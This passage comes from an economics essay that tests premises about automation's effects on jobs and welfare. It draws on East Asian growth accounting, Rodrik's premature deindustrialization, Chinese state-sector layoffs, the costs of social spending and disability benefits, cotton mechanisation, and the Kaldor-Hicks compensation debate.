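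Suppose that, in the earlier example, better machines let 80 workers do the work of 100 and cost no more than the old ones. Twenty people go back to the farm and lose 30 each. But profit per worker rises from 70 to 120, so employment grows by 27% a year instead of 20%. By the fourth year there are 211 factory jobs, against 207 without the better machines.

In this example, total employment recovers and then rises above the level it would otherwise have reached. But this depends on owners reinvesting at home, in factories that still need workers, and on customers buying the extra output at the old price. Lewis noted that owners may prefer to invest abroad, which reduces the demand for labour at home. The twenty workers who left may not be among those hired later.

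### Land, schools, investment and exports

The model does not explain why these countries invested so much or why ordinary families shared in the results. Land reform is part of the reason families did. After 1945, the governments of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea made landlords give up land and sold it cheaply to the tenants. By Lewis's logic, this should also have raised factory pay, because a farmer who keeps his whole crop needs a higher wage to leave the land than a tenant who hands over half. China let households farm for themselves from the late 1970s, though the land stayed in collective ownership. India redistributed much less land.

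Schooling spread quickly. Between 1966 and 1990, the share of South Korean workers who had never been to school fell from 31% to 6%, and the share who had reached secondary school rose from 27% to 75%. In Taiwan, the share with some secondary schooling rose from 26% to 68%. Young estimates that better education added about 1% a year to the effective supply of labour in each economy he studied.

More people also went out to work. As birth rates fell and women took paid jobs, the working share of the population rose from 27% to 36% in South Korea and from 28% to 37% in Taiwan. This added more than a percentage point a year to the growth of output per head. As with American family incomes, some of this growth came from women being paid for work they had previously done unpaid at home.

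Lewis thought the central problem of development was how a country that invested 4% or 5% of its income came to invest 12% to 15%. South Korea invested about 5% in the early 1950s, 20% in the mid-1960s and nearly 40% by 1991. Taiwan went from about 10% to a peak of 27% in 1975.

Exports supplied customers for Asia's growing factory output. The American textile and steel industries that Bessen studied eventually shed workers because Americans had enough cloth and steel. A small country that sells to the whole world is far from that limit, since a Taiwanese shoe factory that cuts its costs can take orders from factories elsewhere. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik 2015) shows in a formal model that if a country is too small to affect world prices, faster productivity growth in its factories always raises their share of employment. The same improvement can lower that share in a large or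 closed economy, where the extra output pushes prices down.

This may be the most important difference between South Korea and the United States in 1975. It also means that Asia's success came partly from customers in other countries and, to some extent, at the expense of workers there, including Americans in occupations exposed to Chinese competition.

### Inputs or productivity

Young wanted to know how much of this growth came from using more labour and capital and how much from using them better. His method, growth accounting, splits the growth of output as follows:

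output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + total factor productivity growth.

In South Korea, output outside farming grew by 10.4% a year. Capital grew by 13.7% a year and received 32% of income, so it contributed 4.4 percentage points of that growth. Labour, adjusted for education and experience, grew by 6.4% and received 68%, so it also contributed 4.4 points. The remaining 1.6 points are growth in total factor productivity. The table gives the results for the four economies, in percentage points a year.

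| 1966–1990 | Output growth | From capital | From labour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, excluding farming | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, excluding farming | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Hong Kong (to 1991) | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |

(Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Productivity in rich countries and in Latin America had grown about as fast as in the Asian economies over equally long periods. Asian output grew at an almost unprecedented rate, but on these figures the productivity growth was ordinary.

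This contradicted the World Bank's 1993 book on the "East Asian miracle". According to Birdsall, in *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle*, the Bank argued that exporting taught firms new technology, which drove high total factor productivity growth. In 2002, Chang-Tai Hsieh checked Young's results using wages and the return on capital instead of quantities. If Singapore had simply piled up machinery, the return on capital should have fallen, but it had not. His estimates of annual productivity growth were more than two points higher than Young's for Singapore and one point higher for Taiwan, but about the same for South Korea and Hong Kong. Crafts (1999), in *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis*, surveyed the literature and came closer to Young's view, finding total factor productivity growth "somewhat disappointing" in general. The Singaporean figure is doubtful, but heavy investment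 clearly contributed much of the growth in all four economies.

The dispute matters less for premise 1, which is about output per hour, because output per hour grew quickly on every estimate. Output per worker rose by more than 5% a year in both South Korea and Taiwan, while hours stayed roughly constant. The accounts are less helpful about automation, because they count both a machine that replaces five weavers and a loom for a newly hired weaver as capital. A large contribution from capital could therefore mean either. Employment is better evidence. Factory jobs grew by about 6% a year in both countries, which suggests that most of the new machinery arrived together with new workers.

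### Catching up with existing technology

The main weakness of Asia as evidence about automation is that machines had not displaced most of its new industrial workers. Korean and Taiwanese firms could buy looms, furnaces and ship designs that richer countries had already developed, and sell the products to those countries. Their new workers came mostly from farms where their labour added little to output. Farm machinery did spread in East Asia, but much of it came after young people had left and farmers were short of workers.

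Most East Asian farmers, like the Mississippi family that moved to Chicago for a factory job, left for better jobs rather than being displaced by machines. McKinsey's example therefore shows that a fast-growing economy can move an enormous number of people into better work, but it is much weaker evidence that people recover after machines displace them.

### Fewer factory jobs for later developers

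The Asian path to better work may be hard to repeat. Rodrik examined 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012. As a country gets richer, factory jobs normally rise and then fall as a share of all jobs. That share peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy when income was about $14,000 a head in 1990 dollars, but it seems to have peaked at about $700 in India and many African countries. Across the sample, countries since 1990 have reached the peak at roughly a third of the earlier income level. This early decline was worst in Latin America, and Asia largely avoided it. Countries that exported manufactures lost fewer factory jobs than others.

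Rodrik's model suggests why a poor country might lose factory jobs without automating much. For a small country that trades freely, the factory share of employment rises or falls with

change in the world price of manufactures + factory productivity growth − productivity growth elsewhere in the economy.

Suppose that productivity grows by 3% a year in Peru's factories and by 1% in the rest of its economy, but the relative price of manufactures falls by 3% a year because factories abroad are becoming more efficient. The 2-point lead in productivity growth minus the 3% fall in price is −1%, so Peru's factories lose workers to other sectors even though they are improving. Automation in one country can therefore displace workers in another, where few people share in the profits, although consumers there do get cheaper goods. Rodrik thinks trade mattered more than technology in poor countries,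 and technology more in rich ones.

Using newer data, Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021) found in *A manufacturing renaissance?* that the decline in the factory share of employment was widespread until the early 2000s and then reversed. Between 2010 and 2018, the share rose from 11.9% to 13.4% in developing Asia and from 7.2% to 8.4% in sub-Saharan Africa. But the African increase disappears when the sample includes only Rodrik's countries, and most of the new African jobs seem to have been in small unregistered firms that sell to local customers, very different from Korean shipbuilding. *Manufacturing in Structural Change* (Bekhti, 2025) covers more than 145 countries up to 2019 and still finds a significant decline, concentrated in certain regions. In a projection reported by Africa Briefing, factory jobs stay below 8% of employment in low-income countries.

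How much this matters depends on whether factories are special. Rodrik argued in 2013 that they were, because factory productivity in poor countries tended to catch up with that in rich countries regardless of other problems in the economy. In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026) used better data on 68 countries and found no such tendency between 1990 and 2018. They did find modest catching up in farming and in market services such as retail, transport and finance.

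One paper traces the disagreement to workers whom firms leave off the books. If a factory employs 100 people throughout and its output stays the same, but it reports 100 workers one year and 80 some years later, its output per reported worker rises by 25%. The earlier data came from surveys of registered firms, and the catch-up in that data disappears without the countries where coverage fell most.

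Countries that lose factory jobs early might still develop through services. India's software and business services sell to the world, but, as Rodrik notes of such industries in general, they need skilled people and cannot employ many former farmers. Shops and restaurants can, but their sales depend on local incomes. Farming's share of Indian employment even rose, from about 43% in 2018–19 to 46% in 2023–24, after many workers went home during the pandemic. India has cut extreme poverty without an East Asian factory boom, but it has moved far fewer people into better-paid work than East Asia did.

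### China's state-sector layoffs

From about 1997, during China's boom, state-owned firms cut tens of millions of jobs while the economy grew by about 8% a year. *Economic restructuring and retirement in urban China* (Giles, 2009) explains that state firms had kept far more staff than they needed because the government wanted full employment. Competition from other firms then turned the state firms' profits into losses, which by the mid-1990s threatened the banks. Although machines did not cause these job losses, the workers were in much the same position as people whose jobs a machine has taken. They had expected to keep their jobs for life, and the economy around them was growing faster than almost any other in history.

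Estimates of layoffs during China's state-sector reform vary with the period and the definition. State firms and urban collectives laid off about 25.5 million people between 1998 and 2001, and *The Rusted "Iron Rice Bowl"* (2024) puts the total for the whole reform at around 34 million. In a survey of five large cities in late 2001, 18.5% of working-age men and 26.4% of working-age women had lost a job involuntarily at least once.

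Towns and cities added an average of about 6.5 million jobs a year in the dozen years after 1990, even though the state firms' workforce halved. But many of the laid-off workers fared badly. The government reported that about two-thirds of those laid off from state firms between 1998 and 2001 had found new work, but Giles concludes that the growing private sector absorbed "only a fraction" of displaced workers, and that many spent long periods unemployed or gave up looking. Unemployment among registered city residents reached 11.1% in 2002. In *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*, Giles, Park and Cai (2006) found that labour force participation fell by 8.9% in the five cities, with older workers and women most affected.

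The Lewis model helps explain why the boom did not rescue laid-off workers. More than 100 million rural migrants were working in the cities, and Giles suggests that they may have held down wages in the informal jobs for which laid-off workers competed. Surplus labour from the farms kept factories growing, but it also gave employers little reason to hire a 47-year-old woman from a closed textile mill.

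Younger people, better-educated people and those without benefits found work sooner, while people with early-retirement pensions were the slowest to return. By 2002, more than 80% of men aged 45 to 50 were in the labour force, compared with 44% of men within five years of their retirement age of 60. Among women within five years of their retirement age of 55, the share was 25%.

Not all of this was hardship. The great majority of early retirees received fairly generous pensions for life. Giles found that women with a child of college age were 60% more likely than other women to return to work within a year, presumably because they had fees to pay. This suggests that some of the other women could have found jobs but preferred not to.

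People too young for a pension had much less to fall back on. *The Limited Job Prospects of Displaced Workers* notes that state firms had to provide living allowances and help with finding work. But in a 2002 survey of 66 cities, only 28% of people who described themselves as laid off were receiving the benefit. Most people who lost jobs in the five cities relied on other members of their household, according to the working version of the paper by Giles, Park and Cai. The urban poverty rate was 5.1% in 2002, but it approached 17% in five north-eastern cities whose mines or oilfields had run out.

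This counts against premise 2. If growth of 8% a year left so many existing workers without jobs, slower growth can hardly guarantee that displaced workers will find new ones. The comparison is not exact, because a government closing overstaffed firms can dismiss more people at once than automation that spreads gradually would.

### Robots in Chinese factories

Chinese factories now provide a more direct test, because they are automating work that people already do. They installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed Chinese households over several years in *How do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (2022). A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered workers' employment by about 7.5% and their hourly earnings by about 9%. Less-educated workers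 bore most of the loss. Exposed workers were more likely to take technical training and more likely to retire early, as older staff at the state firms had done twenty years before.

These estimates compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they leave out any jobs that cheaper goods created across the country. But the workers they cover were losing work to machines, while few of the farmers who formed East Asia's middle class were.

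## What it costs to support people who do not work

Premise 3 is that the gains from automation exceed the cost of supporting people who do not get new jobs. Whether this is true depends on how many people need support, how much each receives, and how workers respond to the taxes that pay for it.

### What "unable to contribute" can mean

Discussions of automation often mention people who cannot contribute economically. The phrase can describe at least four situations.

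| Situation | Example | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to do any paid work | A man with advanced dementia | Medical progress |
| Able to work, but worth less to employers than the lowest legal or liveable wage | A slow packer who adds $6 an hour to a warehouse's income, where the minimum wage is $7.25 | Training, better equipment or a wage subsidy |
| Able to earn a normal wage, but unmatched to a job | A machinist whose nearest vacancy is 300 miles away | Help with moving, or more demand nearby |
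| Working without pay | A woman who looks after her father full time | Paid care, if she wants a job |

Dementia rules out a job regardless of technology, but the packer's position depends on his tools and on the law. Automation can also put people in his position. A strong man who read poorly was useful on most farms in 1920, but he would be much less useful on a farm that runs on sensors and spreadsheets.

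A woman who looks after her father contributes a great deal, but GDP excludes her unpaid work. If she took a job that added $30,000 to output and paid a nurse $30,000 to replace her at home, GDP would rise by $60,000, although her father would get the same care.

#### Workers whom nobody would hire at any wage

After the 2008 recession, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that many of the long-term unemployed had a marginal product of zero, meaning that an employer who hired one of them would gain nothing, even before paying a wage. The hypothesis as given in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* is that some of these people would destroy value, and employers cannot tell which ones.

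Suppose ten applicants to a restaurant look alike on paper. Nine would each add $30,000 a year to its income, and the tenth would do $300,000 of damage by giving the customers food poisoning. If the restaurant hires one at random, it loses $3,000 on average before it pays any wages. It therefore hires no one, and the nine good workers stay unemployed too.

Yudkowsky asked why this had not happened in 1950 and offered two possible reasons. Fear of lawsuits may have made references from former employers unreliable, and so many capable people may now get degrees that employers think worse of those without them.

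The post started a dispute on the forum LessWrong in 2013. One critic described a willing, honest young man with an IQ of 70 who can lift 40 pounds but reads at the level of an eight-year-old, and asked how many businesses on Main Street would offer him a job. Farms used to employ many such people. The critic added that a bad worker can cost far more than his wage, since a video of one employee spitting in the food can damage a restaurant chain.

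Yudkowsky replied that people of the same ability found work in 1920, when employers had as much reason to distrust them, and that people still cook, drive and do laundry for pay. He thought the obstacles on his own list, such as licensing and tight money, were more likely causes. He noted that German unemployment had fallen from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012, and argued that a boom could not employ people who were truly unemployable. The critic answered that the hypothesis is about workers at the margin, and that a boom changes who is worth hiring.

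Later events favour Yudkowsky's view that most of these people could work. The number of Americans unemployed for more than six months fell from over 4 million in mid-2013 to about 1.2 million at the end of 2019, while the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from 76% to 80%. Neither their abilities nor the licensing rules had changed much, which suggests that weak demand had been the main obstacle. But the critic's last point still holds, because some of them returned to work only when the labour market was unusually strong. The number of "unemployable" people therefore depends partly on how badly employers need staff.

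### School, retirement and shorter hours

Productivity growth also lets people choose to work less. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment*, a 2018 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, argued that the industrial revolution caused technological unemployment, which economists missed because the people who stopped working became pupils and pensioners. The blogger replied that figures for people aged 25 to 55 largely avoid this problem. He also doubted that a shorter working life counted as unemployment, any more than women's entry into paid work counted as "technological superemployment".

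Whether the reader is right depends on what these people would have done if offered a job at the usual pay. A woman of 66 who turns down work because she would rather garden has gained from higher productivity. Retirement statistics also count a man of 60 who gives up after fifty applications and calls himself retired, as many of the workers laid off by Chinese state firms did.

Nearly two-thirds of American men over 65 were in the labour force in 1900, and fewer than one in five in 1990. Much of this decline was surely welcome, since pensions and savings let men stop work before their health forced them to. Retirement also lasted at least four years longer in 2022 than in 1980 in OECD countries, most of them rich, according to the OECD's *Society at a Glance 2024*.

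A state pension costs taxpayers the same whether or not the pensioner wanted to stop work. But the pensioner's choice matters when judging automation, because chosen leisure is a benefit and forced idleness is a harm. Someone who cuts her week from 40 hours to 32, by contrast, gives up a fifth of her pay, so she pays for her own leisure apart from some lost tax.

### How the burden grows

Suppose that a share *n* of adults does not work and that each of them receives a fraction *b* of a worker's pay. If there are 100 adults and each worker earns 1, benefits cost 100*nb* and workers together earn 100(1 − *n*). The tax rate that pays for the benefits is therefore

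*nb* ÷ (1 − *n*).

| Share of adults not working | Tax rate if benefits are 40% of pay | Tax rate if pay then doubles and benefits stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 93% | 47% |

The rate climbs faster and faster because each person who stops working adds a recipient and removes a taxpayer.

When the share of adults without work rises from 30% to 50%, a worker who earned 100 and kept 83 now keeps 60. If benefits rise along with pay, she needs to earn 138 to keep 83 again, which takes about 16 years with pay growth of 2% a year. If benefits stay at 40 in real terms, she needs 123, with 83 for herself and 40 for the one non-worker each worker now supports. That takes about 10 years, but by then a non-worker's income has fallen from 40% to 33% of a worker's pay.

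The level of pay does not appear in the formula. If benefits keep pace with wages, a country in which half of adults do not work needs a 40% tax however rich it becomes. Growth can still leave workers better off, because the 60% they keep is worth more, but the tax rate falls only if benefits fall behind wages or more people work.

The speed of the change therefore matters a great deal. If pay grew by 2% a year and the rise from 30% to 50% took fifty years, workers' take-home pay would nearly double. If the rise took five years, take-home pay would fall by about 20%.

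These calculations assume that pay rises in line with productivity. Typical American pay has grown much more slowly than productivity since 1973, and at that rate workers would need more than fifty years to get the 38% rise. The formula also puts the whole tax on pay, which would become a serious problem if automation shifted income from workers to the owners of machines.

The other important assumption is that taxes do not reduce work. When 30% of adults are out of work, someone who takes a job gives up a benefit of 40 and keeps 83 after tax, so working adds 43 to her income. When half are out of work, it adds only 20. If some people then decide not to work for so little, *n* rises, the tax goes up and working pays even less.

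### A century of social spending

Before the twentieth century, governments spent very little on people who did not work. Lindert's *Social spending and the welfare state* gives public spending since 1820 on health, pensions, unemployment, family benefits and housing as a share of GDP. The table's last column comes from the OECD's *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025) and covers 2024, except for Britain (2023) and Japan (2022).

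| | 1900 | 1930 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 19.8% |
| Britain | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 15.6% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| France | 0.6% | 1.1% | 13.4% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 30.6% |
| Sweden | 0.9% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 24.8% | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| Japan | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Public social spending across all OECD countries averages 21.0% of GDP in the latest data. No country spent as much as 20% before the 1960s. Small differences between years mean little, because definitions have changed. Our World in Data's *Public social expenditure as a share of GDP* (2025) adjusts for one such change by applying the growth rates of an older OECD series to a newer one, which assumes that both would have followed the same trend.

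Most of the money goes to health care and old people. The next table uses Lindert's figures, as percentages of GDP.

| | US, 1910 | US, 2010 | Britain, 1910 | Britain, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Old age | 0 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Unemployment and job programmes | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Welfare and family benefits | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Housing | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
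| Schools (not in the totals above) | 1.4 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

(Disability benefits and some smaller programmes account for the rest of the 2010 totals.)

Even in 2010, when nearly one American worker in ten was unemployed, benefits and programmes for the unemployed cost only 1.2% of GDP. By comparison, the OECD (2020) put average public spending at 7.8% of GDP on pensions and 5.6% on health, out of a total of about 20%. These figures show that rich countries can afford to support many retired and sick people, but they are much weaker evidence on whether those countries could afford to support many displaced workers of 40.

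Social spending is also an imperfect measure of the support burden. It includes health care for people with jobs, and it leaves out private insurance and pensions, which came to 12.8% of GDP in the United States in 2021, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. More importantly, it leaves out the support people give their relatives. Lindert estimates that private charity in earlier centuries was less than 1% of national income almost everywhere, but many old people lived and ate with their children. When the state began to pay pensions, taxpayers took over some of the cost that families had carried.

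#### More support per person

About 44% of Americans aged 16 and over had no job in 1950, compared with about 40% in 2025, so the rise in social spending was not caused by fewer adults working. By 2025 more people were retired or studying, but far more women had paid jobs. Most of the adults without jobs in 1950 were housewives. Their husbands supported them, and they did a great deal of unpaid work in return. The American record therefore does not show growth supporting a larger share of adults without jobs.

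What rose was public support per person. For pensions, Lindert separates this from ageing with an equation close to the burden formula:

pension spending ÷ GDP = old people's share of the population × (pension spending per old person ÷ GDP per head).

In Britain in 1910, people aged 65 and over were 5.7% of the population, and the state spent about 7% of GDP per head on pensions for each of them. By 2010 they were 16.2% of the population and the state spent 40% of GDP per head on each, so pension spending rose from 0.4% of GDP to 6.5%. If support had stayed at 7% of GDP per head, ageing alone would have raised spending to only about 1.1% of GDP. The rest of the increase came from British voters using economic growth to make pensions far more generous.

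Some countries, including Germany since 1987 and Sweden since 1992, have since let support per old person fall relative to other people's income without cutting its real value. Others have passed laws that will lower future pensions relative to wages as their populations age. For every 100 people aged 20 to 64, OECD countries had 22 people aged 65 or over in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and they will have 52 by 2050, according to Pension Policy International's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems*. If nothing else changed, the increase from 33 to 52 would raise pension costs by more than half. Yet the OECD projects that public pension spending will rise only from 8.8% to 10.0% of GDP by 2050, partly because of these laws.

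These laws are real examples of benefits lagging behind pay. They ease the burden on taxpayers by giving pensioners a smaller share of what the country produces. They may not survive, because the number of elderly voters is growing too.

### Whether social spending slows growth

*Keys to the Free-Lunch Puzzle* (Lindert, 2009) argues that history and statistics do not show large welfare states growing more slowly, and that the fairest tests find no cost at all. Economists have long expected slower growth because high taxes on work should discourage people from working. *The free-lunch puzzle* (Lindert, 2021) makes the same claim for the past 140 years, arguing that larger social budgets came with no net loss of GDP, skills or work.

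His explanation is that voters in countries with large budgets have had good reason to keep the costs down. These countries raise much of their money from taxes on consumption, which discourage investment less than taxes on profits do. Some of the spending also makes people more productive. Public health care keeps workers healthy, for example, and cheap child care lets mothers take jobs.

Critics doubt that the cost is zero. Andreas Bergh and Magnus Henrekson's review of research on rich countries, *Government Size and Growth* (2011), found that recent studies mostly agree that larger governments go with slower growth. When government grows by 10 percentage points of GDP, annual growth is typically 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower. Bergh and Henrekson warn against reading this as simple cause and effect. They suggest that a country such as Sweden does well despite its large government because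 its citizens trust each other or because it leaves markets free in other respects.

Edward Prescott's *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* (2004) reports that in the early 1970s, working-age people in France and Germany worked slightly more hours than Americans. By the mid-1990s, Germans worked about 25% less than Americans and the French about 32% less. Prescott attributed nearly all of the change to higher taxes. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote replied in 2005 that unions and labour regulation explained much more of it than taxes did, for instance through longer holidays.

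Higher income can also lead to higher social spending, which weakens the most obvious evidence for Lindert's view. Among 70 countries in 2010, he found a correlation of 0.77 between GDP per head and the share of GDP spent on social programmes. Voters in rich countries may be more willing to pay for pensions, so a rich country with a large welfare state might have been even richer without it.

Still, the largest estimates of harm do not fit the American record well. Social spending has risen by about 19 percentage points of GDP since 1930. If each 10 points permanently took 0.5 to 1 points off annual growth, the United States should now be growing one to two points more slowly than it did before the New Deal. But output per head has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, both before and since. A large, lasting loss of growth therefore seems unlikely. Some loss of output through shorter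 hours does seem likely, though people also value the free time.

That supports premise 3, at least within the range that countries have tried. If workers receive 60% of national income, the 40% tax on pay in the earlier example raises 24% of GDP. France, Sweden and several other countries already spend more than that on social programmes, and they also pay for schools, roads and armies. But no rich country has had half of its working-age people living on benefits, and the incentive to work would be much weaker there than in France.

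### Disability benefits and early retirement

Governments spend little on unemployment benefits, but they support some displaced workers through other programs. A machinist with a bad back can keep working as long as his factory is open. If it closes, he may find no other job he can do and apply for a disability benefit.

David Autor and Mark Duggan measured how common this was in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003). Between 1984 and 2001, the share of American adults below retirement age who received federal disability insurance rose by 60%, although the population's health was improving. A 1984 law had made it easier to qualify, particularly for people with pain or mental illness. Benefits had also become more attractive to low-paid workers because the benefit formula is tied to average wages. As low wages fell behind the average, benefits replaced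 more of what these workers could earn.

Autor and Duggan compared states where demand for labour had fallen by different amounts. They concluded that these changes had doubled the chance that a high-school dropout who lost his job would leave the labour force. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so the change lowered the measured unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. This is a reason for caution about the low unemployment rates that optimists cite, because a displaced worker who moves to a disability benefit drops out of the unemployment figures just as he would if he had found a job.

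In the United States, disability benefits kept some borderline applicants out of work, but most of them would not have been working without the benefits either. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) measured this effect using the fact that some examiners are stricter than others. For about 23% of applicants, the decision depended on which examiner they happened to get. Two years later, the employment rate among these applicants was 28 percentage points lower if they had received benefits.

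The rules can also discourage people who recover from working. *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment* includes a Slate Star Codex reader's account of a former schoolmate with severe mental illness who qualified as disabled, got free medication and became well enough to hold a job. If he took one, or even went back to school, he might lose his food stamps, his public housing and the insurance that paid for the medication, so he stays at home and plays video games. This is one second-hand story, but his choice makes sense under rules like these.

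The American disability rolls peaked at almost 9 million workers in 2014 and fell to a little over 7 million in the next ten years, partly because the labour market improved, decisions became stricter and many recipients retired. The Dutch rolls had been much larger relative to the population, approaching a million people around 1990. The Dutch government then made deep cuts, and total social spending fell from 24.0% of GDP in 1990 to 18.9% in 2000, according to Lindert's figures.

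Western European governments also encouraged older workers to retire early. Jonathan Gruber and David Wise, in *Social Security and Retirement around the World* (1999), found that in the early 1960s more than 70% of men aged 60 to 64 were in the labour force in almost all the countries they studied. By the mid-1990s, the share had fallen below 20% in Belgium, France, Italy and the Netherlands. In some of these countries, a man who worked past 60 lost so much in pension payments that he gained very little by working.

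Politicians often defended early retirement as a way to free up jobs for the young, a clear case of the lump of labour fallacy. In a later volume on twelve countries, Gruber, Wise and their colleagues found that young people were no more likely to have jobs where more older people had left work. Early retirement therefore added pensioners without adding young taxpayers, and most of these governments have since raised the retirement age.

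### Men outside the labour force

In 1954, about 98% of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one. By 2014 the figure was about 88%, and it has recovered only slightly since. Roughly one in nine men in this age group is now outside the labour force and so is not counted in the unemployment rate.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers reported in *The Long-Term Decline in Prime-Age Male Labor Force Participation* (2016) that labor force participation among prime-age men with a high-school education or less fell from 97% in 1964 to 83% in 2015. Among college graduates, it fell from 98% to 94%.

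Several popular explanations for the decline in men's labour force participation do not fit well. Wives' earnings could have supported only a minority of the men outside the labour force, since fewer than a quarter had a working wife, and more than a third were poor. Disability insurance covered 1% of men in this age group in 1967 and 3% in 2014, and the council estimated that it explained at most half a percentage point of the decline. Video games cannot explain how the decline started, because it began in the 1950s.

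Wages are better evidence, as they were for the cotton pickers. The pay of less-educated men fell relative to that of graduates, which suggests that demand for their labour fell rather than that they lost interest in work. Automation is one plausible cause of the fall in pay, along with imports and the decline of unions. The large number of Americans in prison also matters, because employers avoid men with criminal records.

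Premise 3 is hardest to defend for this group. The economy grew for decades while more of these men stopped working. The country could easily have afforded to support them, but many lived in poverty or depended on parents and partners.

### Cotton machines and federal welfare

Automation can also change who wants to pay. Before the Second World War, white landowners in the American South needed many people to pick cotton and could not watch them all. Alston and Ferrie (1999) describe an unwritten bargain, which they call paternalism, in which workers, many of them Black, gave loyal service and the landowner protected them from violence and provided other services in kind. Protection was worth a lot to people without civil rights. Collins's review of their book, *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, lists medical care, legal help and credit among the other services.

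Federal pensions threatened this arrangement because workers who received them had less need of a patron. In *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, Alston and Ferrie (1985) argue that Southern members of Congress resisted new welfare programmes in the 1930s to keep farm labour cheap and dependent. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers and domestic servants, who made up most of the Black workforce in the South.

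As cotton picking was mechanised, piece rates for pickers fell by 31% in real terms between 1949 and 1964. Grove and Heinicke conclude that pickers disappeared mainly because demand for them fell, rather than because city wages drew them away. They attribute much of the fall in demand to machines and to federal programmes that cut cotton acreage. Landowners no longer needed a large, loyal workforce, so they had less reason to oppose federal welfare. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) connects the mechanisation of the harvest in the 1950s with the later growth of the welfare state. In 1964, congressional committees under Southern control let through both the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, a central part of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Much of the money would go to Northern cities, which gave displaced farm workers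 another reason to leave.

The timing fits this account well, but the civil rights movement was also at its height, and Johnson had large majorities in Congress after the 1964 election. Mechanisation probably weakened one powerful group's opposition, but it probably wasn't enough to create the programmes by itself.

This case partly supports premise 3 and partly counts against it. The machines that replaced the pickers also helped make federal support politically possible, but the support came late. The food stamp programme spread county by county and did not cover the whole country until the mid-1970s, so a family that lost its picking work in 1955 could have waited ten or twenty years for food stamps.

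## Compensation that was possible and compensation that was paid

Premise 5, that the gains from automation have outweighed its costs, can be true even if the cotton pickers' families never recovered, depending on what "outweighed" means.

### Better for everyone or better in total

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few machines meet this standard. A loom that enriches a million customers but leaves one weaver poorer for life fails it. Fuller, Eastman and Dewbre (1973), in *Marketing Efficiency and Equity*, write that the standard favours existing arrangements because most policies require somebody to give something up.

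Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the weaker compensation test in 1939. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Cheaper grain hurt landlords, but the government could have made up their losses by taxing the people who gained. Kaldor thought economists could therefore say that repeal raised the country's income. He considered whether to pay the landlords a political question.

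Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that the compensation test has a flaw, because a change and its reversal can both pass it. Suppose Ann has two loaves and Ben has one cheese. A new cheese-making machine draws labour out of baking, which leaves Ann with one loaf and Ben with two cheeses. Both would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of either.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
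| With the machine | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |
| With the machine, if Ben gives Ann a cheese | 1 loaf, 1 cheese | 1 cheese |
| Machine scrapped, if Ann gives Ben a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf, 1 cheese |

Introducing the machine passes the test, because Ben could give Ann a cheese. She would be better off than with her old two loaves, and he would still have his one cheese. But scrapping the machine also passes, because Ann could then give Ben a loaf. He would prefer that to two cheeses, and she would still have one loaf. In either case, if the giver gave slightly less, both would gain. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The problem is most likely to arise with changes that shift many prices and incomes, such as half a country moving off the land. A machine that makes one minor food cheaper is unlikely to cause it.

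Ian Little's objection, in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), applies to small changes too. He wanted economists to judge a change together with the redistribution it actually causes, because compensation that is never paid doesn't help the people who lost. The loom in the first table of terms passes the test, but if the weavers receive nothing, they are still $6 million poorer. Anyone who calls that result an improvement has to assume that a dollar matters as much to a weaver as to the owner.

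### Whether losses even out

Hicks replied in 1941 that if a country adopts every change that passes the test, almost everybody will probably come out ahead eventually, because the people who lose from one change gain from others.

Suppose a country makes 100 changes during a lifetime, and each gives 90% of people $200 and costs the other 10% $900. If chance decides who loses each time, the average person gains $9,000 in total, and fewer than one person in 200 ends up behind. If the same tenth of the population loses every time, each of them loses $90,000 in total, even though every change passed the test.

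The defence therefore works only if the same people do not keep losing and each loss is small enough to recover from. A telephone operator who lost her career at 45 had little time left to benefit from other people's inventions. According to Fuller and colleagues, the economist Theodore Schultz replied that losses from progress accumulate in particular classes, occupations and places. The history of farm work in California supports his claim.

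### The tomato harvester

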